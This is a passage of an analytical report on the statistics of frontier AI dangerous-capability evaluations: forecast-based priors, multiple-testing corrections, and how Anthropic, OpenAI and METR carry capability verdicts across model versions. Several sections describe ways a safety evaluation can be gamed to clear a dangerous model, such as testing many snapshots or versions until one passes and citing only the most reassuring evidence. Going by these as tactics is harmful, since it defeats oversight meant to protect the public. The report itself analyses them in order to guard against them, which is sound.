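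"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted most of its curves on 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. In a separate test on agent tasks, where a model takes many actions in a row, the paper accurately predicted GPT-4's score from much weaker models. Predictions published in May 2024 were checked four months later against 20 newer models, again with good results. But the method needs a new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so it can't forecast the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet.

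*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) starts from the release date instead. Its preferred method predicts a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then predicts a benchmark score from that rating. The paper tests several methods on 38 existing models by hiding the later results and forecasting them from the earlier ones. For a forecast of 65%, the last column below converts the errors for the best models at each time into equivalent tasks.

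| Basis of the forecast | Typical error | Worth in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, then chatbot rating | 19.7 points | 5 |
| Release date alone | 12.5 points | 14 |
| Release date, then chatbot rating | 9.5 points | 24 |
| Release date, then combined benchmark score | 8.2 points | 33 |

A developer should discount these weights, because some of the test periods were only two months long and the benchmarks were mostly sets of questions rather than research projects. If the developer widens the 9.5-point error by half to allow for this, the forecast is worth about 10 tasks instead of 24, which is the weight in the invented example.

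The uncertainty was much larger for research itself. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that AI agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, around December 2026. Their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so a prior based on this forecast would hardly affect a verdict.

A third approach puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

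score = σ(a × (C − D))

where a reflects how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They estimated these values from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The index explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but small errors on the index become large errors in hours. An error of about 0.2 units, the range spanned by the ten best models, would roughly double or halve the predicted horizon.

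### The forecasting record

Ho and colleagues checked what extending the index's trend in September 2024 would have predicted for the following year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, later compared eight possible trend curves, judging each mainly by its forecasts up to six months ahead. It reports strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures: Epoch AI's general capability index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. On those three, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't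 determine a growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change. But Epoch AI also warns that the other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies can train models heavily. The trend on such tasks may be a poor guide to whether a system can choose a good research question.

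People's forecasts have also been too cautious at times. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest task that the best model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from AI experts, 3.5 hours from people with strong forecasting records and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast could still prove right, but most of the increase they expected by December had already happened.

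On 14 January, a METR employee predicted that the length of tasks models complete half the time, known as their time horizon, would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast's middle range was 15 to 40 hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the forecast already looked much too low in February, when Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which gave the employee some reason beyond the 12-hour estimate to revise the forecast.

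Forecasts based on capability indices have been both too low and too high. Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon* reports that Epoch AI's index implied a time horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while METR measured about five. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos Preview, nearly twice the measured value. If horizons double every four months, a twofold error in the horizon equals a four-month error in timing.

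Part of the error for Opus 4.5 may come from describing a model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to do better on a coding benchmark than the index predicted, and worse on one that used images. A prior based on a general index would then be too low for a model that is especially good at coding, which is a problem when the capability in question is AI research.

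### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecast adds information only if it is based on something other than the test result. If the developer calculates an index that includes the system's 11 out of 20, then uses that index as a prior for the same 11 out of 20, the developer counts the test twice. Counting it twice at full weight would lower the probability from 31% to 25% without any new evidence.

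Two groups of forecasters took some care not to predict a benchmark score from itself or from a similar test. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of the combined score they used to predict it. Ruan and colleagues removed a set of school mathematics problems before predicting results on arithmetic, but they note that their method doesn't account for test answers leaking into a model's training data, which could raise both the forecast and the result.

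Combined indices can also contain hidden double counting. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight in their method. A developer with five suites of short coding tasks and one long research project could therefore get an index that mostly measures performance on short coding tasks.

Other overlaps are harder to see. Todd contrasts an estimate that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index with Anthropic's own version of the index, on which the model made about six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both used Anthropic's data and that the first had only been converted to Epoch AI's scale. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its authors' original model used METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would replace software engineers. A developer that took its prior from that model and then added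 a METR result would be counting METR's tests twice.

People disagree about whether agreement between two trends is reassuring. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress on METR's tasks has roughly doubled in speed, and treats a similar change in Epoch AI's index as a check on that claim. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* replies that both changes may come from a shared flaw in measurement, since AI models and their benchmarks develop together. Two indices built mostly from coding and mathematics deserve less weight than two independent ones, as do two suites of similar short tasks.

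Revenue is more independent, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Todd calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But the growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, became a larger share of the total. Revenue also reflects prices and demand, so it's weak evidence about whether a system can do research.

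### When the trend breaks

Forecasts are least reliable when the rate of progress changes, which is also when a developer most needs to notice the change. Using data up to late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that growth in their index rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. If their index is converted to time horizons using their method, someone who kept using the old rate for a year after the change would have predicted a horizon too short by a factor of about 3.5.

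Even when the break in the trend is visible, forecasters disagree on whether the doubling time is 7 months or 3.5 months, depending on how many years of data they include. Starting from a horizon of five hours, a 7-month doubling time gives 16 hours after a year, while a 3.5-month doubling time gives 54 hours.

Waiting for clear evidence of a break can delay recognition of a real one. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who thought an acceleration 20% likely should then raise that to about 40%, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to conclude that progress has accelerated.

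The weight of the prior matters too. The next table uses the same 65% forecast but changes how many tasks it is worth.

| Weight of the forecast | Probability after 7 of 20 | Probability after 11 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1% | 31% |
| 5 tasks | 3% | 39% |
| 10 tasks | 5% | 43.5% |
| 20 tasks | 10% | 51% |
| 100 tasks | 50% | 78% |

Giving a trend forecast the weight of 100 tasks can leave a system that solved only 7 of 20 with an even chance of having reached the 60% line. Such a strong prior would cause many false alarms, and it can also hide a dangerous system. Suppose the trend predicts 40%, the developer gives that forecast the same weight, and the system solves 18 of 20. The probability that it has reached the line is then about half a percent, compared with 99.8% under a uniform prior.

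A sensible developer would reject the first of those numbers and doubt the forecast, because under that prior a score of 18 or more had only about a 1 in 40,000 chance. The developer could build this doubt into the prior from the start. For example, the prior could assign a 90% chance that the trend holds and a 10% chance that it has broken, with every success rate equally likely if it has broken.

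After the test, the developer reweights each possibility by how probable it made the score. The chance of exactly 18 out of 20 is 4.8% if the trend has broken and 0.002% if it holds. Almost all the weight therefore moves to the broken trend, and the probability that the system has reached the line rises to about 99%. Even if the developer had given a break only a 1% chance beforehand, that probability would be 95%.

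Allowing for a break in the trend changes the result little when nothing unusual happens. In the original example, with a 65% forecast worth ten tasks and a score of 11, a 10% chance of a break lowers the probability only from 43.5% to 42.8%. But a modest surprise may not shift the mixture much, so the developer should also give the forecast less weight. Halving its weight to five tasks is reasonable if half the data behind it comes from tests that resemble the new one.

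Developers should be especially wary of reassuring forecasts, because several recent forecasts were too low, and the prior should therefore give more weight to capabilities exceeding the forecast. The greater harm from missing a capability is not a further reason, since the cost ratio already accounts for it. The recent forecast errors are not independent, since they partly reflect the same period of fast progress, and progress could slow again. But Planned Obsolescence, which still gives full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 only about a 10% chance, says there is no longer "any solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon".

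Like the cost ratio, the forecast, its weight and the chance of a break should be fixed before the test, and the developer should publish the verdict both with and without the forecast. In the example, someone with a cost ratio of 3 would declare either way, so they don't need to settle whether the forecast counts as evidence. Someone with a ratio of 1.8 would declare only with the forecast. They may do best to run more tasks, because the forecast supplies a third of the total weight when the test has 20 tasks but less than 5% when it has 200.

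## Many thresholds checked at every release

The rules so far apply to one test of one system. A safety policy usually covers several dangerous abilities, and the developer checks all of them each time it releases a model. Suppose a developer sets one threshold each for AI research, biology and hacking, and releases four models a year, which makes 12 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%.

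That is close to a worst case, because the lower-bound rule allows a 5% risk of a false alarm only for a system just below a threshold. A system far below all three thresholds would almost never set off an alarm.

Real tests also share sources of error. If each new model takes the same suite, tasks that happen to suit the models or a fault in the grading can raise every score. The next table assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of tests is equally correlated.

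| Correlation between any two tests | Chance of at least one false alarm in 12 tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 1 | 5% |

False alarms average 0.6 a year in every row. Correlation only makes them cluster, so a developer that sees three alarms at once shouldn't count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Any score or every score

Developers rarely rely on a single score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting a pass condition on a set of evaluations as part of current practice. The wording of that condition determines whether false positives or false negatives accumulate across the evaluations.

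Under an any-of rule, the developer declares that the system has reached the capability level as soon as one score reaches its threshold, so every extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. An all-of rule requires every score to reach its threshold, so extra tests add chances of a miss instead. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives an example of such misses, in which a drug has to show two separate benefits. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each benefit, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising that to 80% would require about a 90% chance for each. With six tests, as in Anthropic's older suite of research tasks, even a 90% chance on each gives only a 53% chance of passing them all.

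Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that a researcher needs to correct for multiple tests only when a single positive result out of several is enough to support one joint claim. If a biology alarm leads only to biology safeguards, and a hacking alarm only to hacking safeguards, each decision depends on one test and still has a 5% risk of a false alarm. But if any of the three alarms halts all development, each release carries a 14% risk of a needless halt.

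*Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* (Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich, 2022) also argues that the correction should depend on the decision. It points out that the FDA is almost certain to make at least one mistake across all its decisions. If the agency corrected for all of them together, it would hardly ever approve a new treatment.

This is a good reason not to group all 12 tests together automatically. However, false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings, and that harm builds up across separate decisions. A developer worried about this could limit the number of false alarms per year, even if each alarm has its own consequences.

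### Why clearing a system needs no correction

Often the developer wants to show that a system is below every threshold, so that it can release the system without extra precautions. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) studied the same problem using upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property separately, with at most a 5% risk of passing one that falls short, and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Berger proved that the overall risk of accepting substandard fabric is still at most 5%.

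Suppose an AI system has reached the line for hacking. The developer can clear the system only if it scores low enough on every test, including the hacking test. The chance of that can't be higher than the chance of a low enough score on the hacking test alone, which is at most 5%. This is true however many other tests there are, and whether or not they are correlated. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test. It extends the upper-bound rule to several abilities without widening any of the bounds.

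The risk is closest to 5% when the system has only just reached one threshold and is far below the others. If it had reached all three, several tests could detect this.

Niehaus and colleagues object that this can make a requirement to pass every test far stricter than intended. If a drug has neither of two required benefits, and each test has a 2.5% risk of a false positive, the chance of wrongly approving the drug is only 0.06%. Raising the risk on each test to 15.8% would bring that chance to 2.5%. Relaxing the tests this way would be dangerous for AI systems, because a system may be good at hacking and poor at biology. The biology test would then offer no protection, so the chance of wrongly clearing the system would be close to 15.8%. The FDA likewise refuses to relax the individual tests when a drug must show every benefit.

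The main drawback is false alarms. In the invented example with 20 tasks and a line of 60%, the developer can clear a system only if it solves 7 or fewer. A system whose true success rate is 40% has a 42% chance of being cleared on one suite but only a 7% chance of being cleared on all three independent suites. With 200 tasks in each suite, the developer would almost always clear it, so the remedy is larger tests rather than looser bounds.

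Berger's guarantee also covers only one release at a time. If four systems in a row have reached the level, and each has a 5% chance of being cleared by mistake, the chance that the developer wrongly clears at least one is about 19%, unless an earlier verdict carries over to later versions. To keep this risk below 5% over a year with four such releases, the developer could allow only about 1.3% at each release.

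### METR's template

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable. It suggests four benchmarks for general ability and four for dangerous abilities, including a programming test for AI research. A model must score below a set mark on all of them, and the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. If the model fails any of these conditions, stricter measures take effect.

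The template leaves the thresholds for companies to fill in, with instructions to set those for dangerous abilities well below the scores of human experts and reference models. On one biology benchmark, for example, the average expert scores 38.4% and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scores 20%.

METR doesn't ask for confidence bounds, so Berger's 5% limit doesn't apply automatically. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the mark would score below it about half the time, so protection against missing a capable model has to come from the gap between the mark and the level that matters. Suppose that level is 60% and the benchmark has 20 tasks. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score below a mark of 40% about 2% of the time, and below a mark of 55% about 24% of the time. A low mark can therefore give the same protection as a confidence bound, but only if the company accounts for the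 number of tasks when choosing it.

A harmless model could also trigger the stricter measures by exceeding the threshold on any one of the eight benchmarks. If it had an independent 10% chance of exceeding each threshold, it would trigger them 57% of the time. This is tolerable because the next step is more thorough testing, and the template calls for a halt only if the developer can't then put the required protections in place.

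In the more thorough tests, the developer looks, for each dangerous ability, for tasks that anyone with the ability should be able to do but the model cannot, even after a serious effort to get it to succeed. One convincing task of this kind may be enough to rule the ability out. If the developer tries ten tasks, and each has a 5% chance of making a capable model look incapable, the chance that at least one wrongly clears the model is about 40%. Here a correction would protect the public, because allowing only a 0.5% risk on each task would keep the total below 5%.

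Under METR's template, an outside organization reviews the evidence, which helps. But the developer reports on the tasks that the model can't do, and the reviewer would also need to know how many other tasks the developer tried.

Developers can make a similar mistake when they compare a new model with an older one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower than an earlier one on biology benchmarks. If the two models were equally good, the new one would score lower on every one of eight independent benchmarks only 0.4% of the time. But if it were equally good on one benchmark and much worse on the other seven, it would score lower on all eight about half the time.

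### What each correction protects

A developer that wants to limit false alarms can choose from several methods. These methods start from the p-value, which here is the chance that a system exactly at the threshold would score at least as high as the tested system did.

| Method | How it works for 12 tests | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Declare if the p-value is at most 5% / 12, or 0.42% | The chance of any false alarm |
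| Holm | Compare the smallest p-value with 5% / 12, the next with 5% / 11 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large | The chance of any false alarm |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 5% / 12, and declare for that test and all those with smaller p-values | The average share of declarations that are false (the false discovery rate) |
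| Error budget | Divide the 5% among the planned tests in advance | The chance of any false alarm over the whole period |
| Anytime-valid bound | Make the bound wide enough to hold after every task | The chance that the bound is ever wrong, whenever testing stops |

Bonferroni and Holm work however the tests are correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg in its usual form needs tests that are independent or positively correlated in a certain way. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven approaches to p-values in AI evaluations. For confidence intervals with fewer than 100 examples, it recommends the Šidák correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. For 12 tests, Šidák allows a 0.43% false-positive risk on each, compared with 0.42% for Bonferroni.

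Suppose the developer's 12 tests each have 20 tasks and a threshold of 60%. The four highest scores are 19, 18, 17 and 17, with p-values of 0.05%, 0.36%, 1.6% and 1.6%. The other eight scores are 16 or lower.

The developer would make four declarations without a correction but only two with Bonferroni, because a score of 17 would no longer be enough. Holm also gives two, since the third p-value would have to be below 0.5%. Benjamini–Hochberg gives all four, because the fourth p-value only has to be below 4 × 5% / 12, or 1.67%. It is more lenient because it allows some false alarms as long as they make up a small share of all declarations. It suits a developer that mainly cares whether people can trust its declarations.

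Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg require all the p-values at once, and a developer can't wait until December to decide about a model it released in January. It could apply them to the three tests at each release, but the 5% limit would then apply to each release separately. With Bonferroni, the developer can judge each result immediately if it knows how many tests it will run. If it plans for four releases but makes six, it will run 18 tests instead of 12, and the thresholds it set for 12 will no longer guarantee the 5% limit.

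A developer can keep within a total error budget of 5% over an unknown number of releases by using half of what remains each time: 2.5% on the first release, 1.25% on the second and so on. But by the sixth release, after dividing that release's share among three thresholds, the developer could declare a threshold reached only on a perfect score of 20 out of 20. Later models are usually more capable, so the share is smallest for the models most likely to have reached a threshold.

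Looking repeatedly at one system's results creates the same problem. If a developer tests a system, then doubles the number of tasks and looks again, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 8%. Under the upper-bound rule, the risk of wrongly clearing a system rises by the same amount. This matters more if the developer wants to clear the system and adds tasks only when the first test doesn't clear it.

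An anytime-valid method removes this advantage. For example, the developer can start with a total of 1, multiply it by 4/3 whenever the system solves a task, and halve it whenever the system fails. If the system's true rate is exactly 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that when the average multiplier is at most 1, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the total after every task and declare that the rate exceeds 60% as soon as it reaches 20. Eleven solved tasks in a row would be enough. After 20 tasks, the system would need to have solved 18 instead of 17, a small increase in exchange for being able to stop at any time.

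### The case against correcting

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, discuss experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm. They argue that corrections for multiple comparisons should be lenient because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and they warn that Bonferroni can hide real risks. They want researchers to publish results with and without a correction, and run studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

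In the 20-task example, a system truly at 75% has a 23% chance of triggering a declaration without a correction but only 9% with Bonferroni. If one of the year's 12 tests involves such a system and the other 11 involve systems just below the line, Bonferroni would prevent about 0.14 false alarms a year and add about 0.13 misses. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least about as bad as a miss. The correction would prevent fewer false alarms if the other 11 systems were further below the line.

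Supporters of correction can reply that a developer that doesn't correct will raise more false alarms as it adds tests, and may therefore avoid adding them. They can also point out that correction causes far fewer missed detections when the tests are large. With 200 tasks, the Bonferroni correction raises the pass mark from 132 to 139, and a system with a true success rate of 75% would still trigger a declaration about 97% of the time.

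A developer that uses the expected-cost rule doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because it weighs each decision by its own probability and costs. It also doesn't need to correct for how many times it looked at the results. But it does need a sensible prior, and it will still get the wrong probability if it leaves out some of the results.

A developer that responds in steps could start monitoring when an uncorrected test raises an alarm, and correct for multiple comparisons only before deciding to halt, preferably using a larger, fresh set of tasks.

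### The tests nobody counts

The 12 tests in the example are only the ones the developer reports. For each score, the developer may have tried several prompts, sets of tools and training snapshots. Five prompts, three sets of tools and four snapshots make 60 versions of a single test. If each version had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 95%. The true figure would be much lower, because the 60 scores would be strongly correlated, but no one could work it out from the best score alone.

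Taking the best score is still reasonable in principle, since people who misuse a model will also look for the best prompt. But a prompt may get the best score by luck. To account for this, the developer can choose the prompt and tools using one set of tasks, then measure the model's score on another.

Scoring methods can hide repeated attempts too. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records hacking challenges scored by "pass@12", which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and tests of AI self-improvement that often allow one attempt. A model with an independent 10% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt would score about 10% with one attempt and 72% with twelve. Both scores are valid, but a threshold set for one method means little for the other.

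Testing many snapshots can also make a dangerous model look safe. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticises Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour in Claude 4 for this reason. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots and used the results to guide training. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had an unstated rule of continuing to train until the model passed enough tests, which would guarantee that the released model mostly passes whether or not it is safe. For example, if ten dangerous snapshots each have an independent 5% chance of passing, a developer that releases the first one to pass would release a dangerous model about 40% of the time.

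Choosing the decisive test after seeing the results has the same effect. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists at least nine sources of evidence on AI research: six tasks in one suite, a second suite, a set of hard programming problems and a staff survey. Looking at all of them is sensible, but if each had an even chance of being reassuring, at least one almost certainly would be, and a company could emphasize that one. The FDA guards against this by telling drug companies to specify every planned measure and analysis in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could keep such plans in a secure registry, where reviewers could check them without making dangerous details public.

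No system card from 2025 or 2026 appears to state a correction for the number of tests. One reason may be that most companies don't decide by a formula. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in their policies, unlike most other developers. A company that decides by overall judgement has no stated error rate to correct, but the most striking of many results can still mislead it. It could at least publish how many models, snapshots, prompts and tests it tried, including those left out of the final score.

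## Whether a declaration should bind later versions

A developer that judges every release afresh can reach opposite verdicts on equally capable versions. Suppose two versions both have a true success rate of 60%, and a version must solve at least 12 of 20 tasks to be declared at the capability level. Each has a 60% chance of passing, so the chance that one passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 48%.

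A developer could also exploit this. If its system is truly at 70%, a single version fails the test only 11% of the time. But if the developer tests three slightly different versions, the chance that at least one fails is 30%. It could then release that version without the precautions.

### A higher line for declaring than for withdrawing

One remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a higher threshold for making a declaration than for withdrawing it, so that the verdict doesn't keep switching. In the 20-task example, the developer could require 13 solved tasks to declare the level reached, and withdraw the declaration only if a later version solves fewer than 10. A score of 10, 11 or 12 would leave the previous verdict in place.

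For a long series of versions exactly at the line, consecutive verdicts then differ about 20% of the time instead of 48%. The trick with three versions also works much less often, because a version with a true solve rate of 70% solves fewer than 10 tasks only 1.7% of the time. The chance that at least one of three does so is 5%.

The higher line delays some correct declarations. A system truly at 70% has a 77% chance of setting off a declaration on its first test, compared with 89% when 12 tasks are enough. But the developer rarely withdraws a correct declaration once it has made one. A system truly at 50% is less likely to set off a false declaration on its first test (13% instead of 25%), but a false declaration then lasts for an average of 2.4 further releases.

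The expected-cost rule can justify such a gap. Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit per release, a miss costs 10, and either introducing or removing the precautions costs half a unit. If p is the probability that the system has reached the level, having the precautions for one release saves 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1. Introducing them is worthwhile if this exceeds 0.5, so p must be above 13.6%. Removing them is worthwhile only if 1 − 11p exceeds 0.5, so p must be below 4.5%.

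With a uniform prior, the developer would declare at 10 or more solved tasks and withdraw at 8 or fewer. If switching had no downside, it would withdraw at 9 as well. If the precautions took months to rebuild, the gap between the two thresholds would be wider.

### Waiting for more than one high score

The developer could also require several high scores in a row. If two consecutive versions must each solve at least 12 tasks, one lucky result can't cause a false alarm by itself. But the rule doesn't account for how far each score is from 12. Two scores of 12 would lead to a declaration, while scores of 14, 11 and 15 would not, because the 11 interrupts the run.

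Cumulative-sum monitoring, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, uses more of the information. The developer starts at zero, adds the number of tasks each version solves beyond 12, and subtracts any shortfall, but never lets the total go below zero. The developer declares the level reached when the total is at least 4. Scores of 14, 11 and 15 give totals of 2, 1 and 4, so the developer makes the declaration at the third version. Without the floor at zero, old, weak versions would build up a large negative total that a capable new version would have to overcome.

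The next table compares the rules for a series of equally capable versions.

| Rule for declaring | Chance of a false alarm within four releases if the true rate is 50% | Average number of releases before a declaration if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One score of 12 or more | 69% | 1.1 |
| One score of 13 or more | 43% | 1.3 |
| Two scores in a row of 12 or more | 16% | 2.4 |
| Cumulative sum of 4 or more | 4% | 2.5 |

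The cumulative sum causes far fewer false alarms than the two-in-a-row rule, with almost the same delay. But both take about 1.3 releases longer than the single-score rule of 12. If the developer releases a version every two months, that means more than two and a half extra months of inadequate precautions. With capability doubling every four months, the system would become about 1.6 times as capable in that time.

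The developer can avoid much of this delay by giving the same version a second set of fresh tasks within days instead of waiting for the next version. It can also start precautions that are easy to put in place after the first high score. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, requiring repeated evidence makes more sense for withdrawing a declaration than for making one.

### When old scores should count

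Pooling combines the results of several versions. If two versions each attempt a different set of 20 tasks, a pass mark of 24 out of 40 keeps the threshold at 60%. Pooling cuts the chance of a false alarm from 25% to 13% when both versions have a true success rate of 50%, and the chance of a miss from 11% to 6% when the true rate is 70%. The benefit is smaller if both versions attempt the same 20 tasks, because the choice of tasks may have favoured both.

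Pooling the two versions' results is a mistake if the new version is much more capable. Suppose the old version's true success rate is 40% and the new one's is 75%, and each attempts 20 tasks. The new version alone would solve at least 12 of its 20 tasks 96% of the time. The two together would solve at least 24 of 40 only about 43% of the time, so the old version's failures would often hide the new one's ability.

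A significance test is a poor way to decide whether to pool scores from two versions, because it can miss a large difference when there are few tasks. If the old version solves 8 of 20 tasks and the new one solves 14, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.11, which isn't significant by the usual standard. The developer should also consider how it made the new model. If the new model is a minor update with the same tools, pooling may be reasonable. If it now reasons at length before answering or can run its own experiments, its predecessor's scores are weak evidence of what it can do.

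Instead of counting old results fully or ignoring them, the developer can give them less weight. Suppose the old version solves 8 of 20 tasks and the new version solves 15 of 20. The pooled result is 23 of 40, which is below 60%. At half weight, the old result counts as 4 of 10, and the total is 19 of 30, or 63%.

The choice of versions also affects estimates of the rate of progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised an estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.)

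### What Anthropic carries forward

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 specified when a model needed a full new assessment. It had to be "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one, which meant meeting either of two conditions:

- automated tests in the risky areas showed an improvement equivalent to at least four times as much effective computing power
- six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated

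The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment. Otherwise, the policy required no further testing, so the new model inherited the old verdict.

Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one, rather than with the last release, prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. If three models in a row each improve 1.8-fold on the one before, their total improvements over the assessed model are 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 5.8-fold, and the third model needs an assessment.

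Elapsed time would often have triggered an assessment before the tests did. Anthropic's current policy gives an example of ordinary progress in which effective scale grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take 3.8 months, and the fourfold condition would become the more important one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did not meet the "notably more capable" standard, so the rule allowed Anthropic to stop there. Anthropic still ran its automated tests and compared the model with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Because Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.1 on many of them, Anthropic gave it the same Level 3 safeguards, again as a precaution and without determining that it had reached the capability level.

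Smaller models didn't automatically inherit those safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at Level 2 in October 2025, as Claude Sonnet 4 had before it. This makes sense if safeguards depend on ability rather than release date or family name. A newer model may be cheaper and weaker than the one that prompted the declaration.

Anthropic has since started to assess how each new model changes its overall picture of risk. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes the model as the most capable Sonnet so far, but no advance on the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. The card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on how the model affects the analysis in the latest Risk Report. With this approach, Anthropic doesn't have to repeat the whole argument for every release, but an error in the Risk Report can carry over to all the model assessments that rely on it.

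### What OpenAI carries forward

OpenAI's High ratings in biology and cybersecurity have lasted through several generations of models, and its framework makes them fairly easy to keep. The framework applies to a new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risks. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards and to need few new ones for most deployments. Once the company has built protection for the High level, giving the next model the same rating takes relatively little extra work.

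The framework also lets a negative finding carry over to some later models. If OpenAI has determined that a model is below the High level, a version that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from that model needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the version is significantly more capable. An incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain needs its own testing.

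In August 2026, OpenAI added a requirement to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", a reference to GPT-5.6 Sol. This covers any later model as capable as Sol from the start, without a new declaration. OpenAI still has to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol, which could be difficult if the model is better at research but worse at hacking.

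### Can a company take a declaration back?

No leading AI company appears to have published a procedure for withdrawing a declaration. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that a newer model is below a level, but the framework doesn't specify whether that finding requires stronger evidence when the previous model was above it. OpenAI's rule about rivals allows it to relax safeguards but not to revise its assessment of what a model can do.

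Anthropic called its Level 3 precautions provisional, which suggests that it could lift them. But for known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises in its current policy to keep its protections "equally or more robust" over time, although the details may change.

Companies can also make an old verdict irrelevant by changing the level. Anthropic's policy no longer includes its older level for replacing an entry-level researcher, and the company's August 2026 Risk Report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Redefining a level can be sensible when the old definition was poor. But a company that had declared the old level reached should say whether the precautions remain, because a new definition is not evidence that a model has become less capable.

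### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

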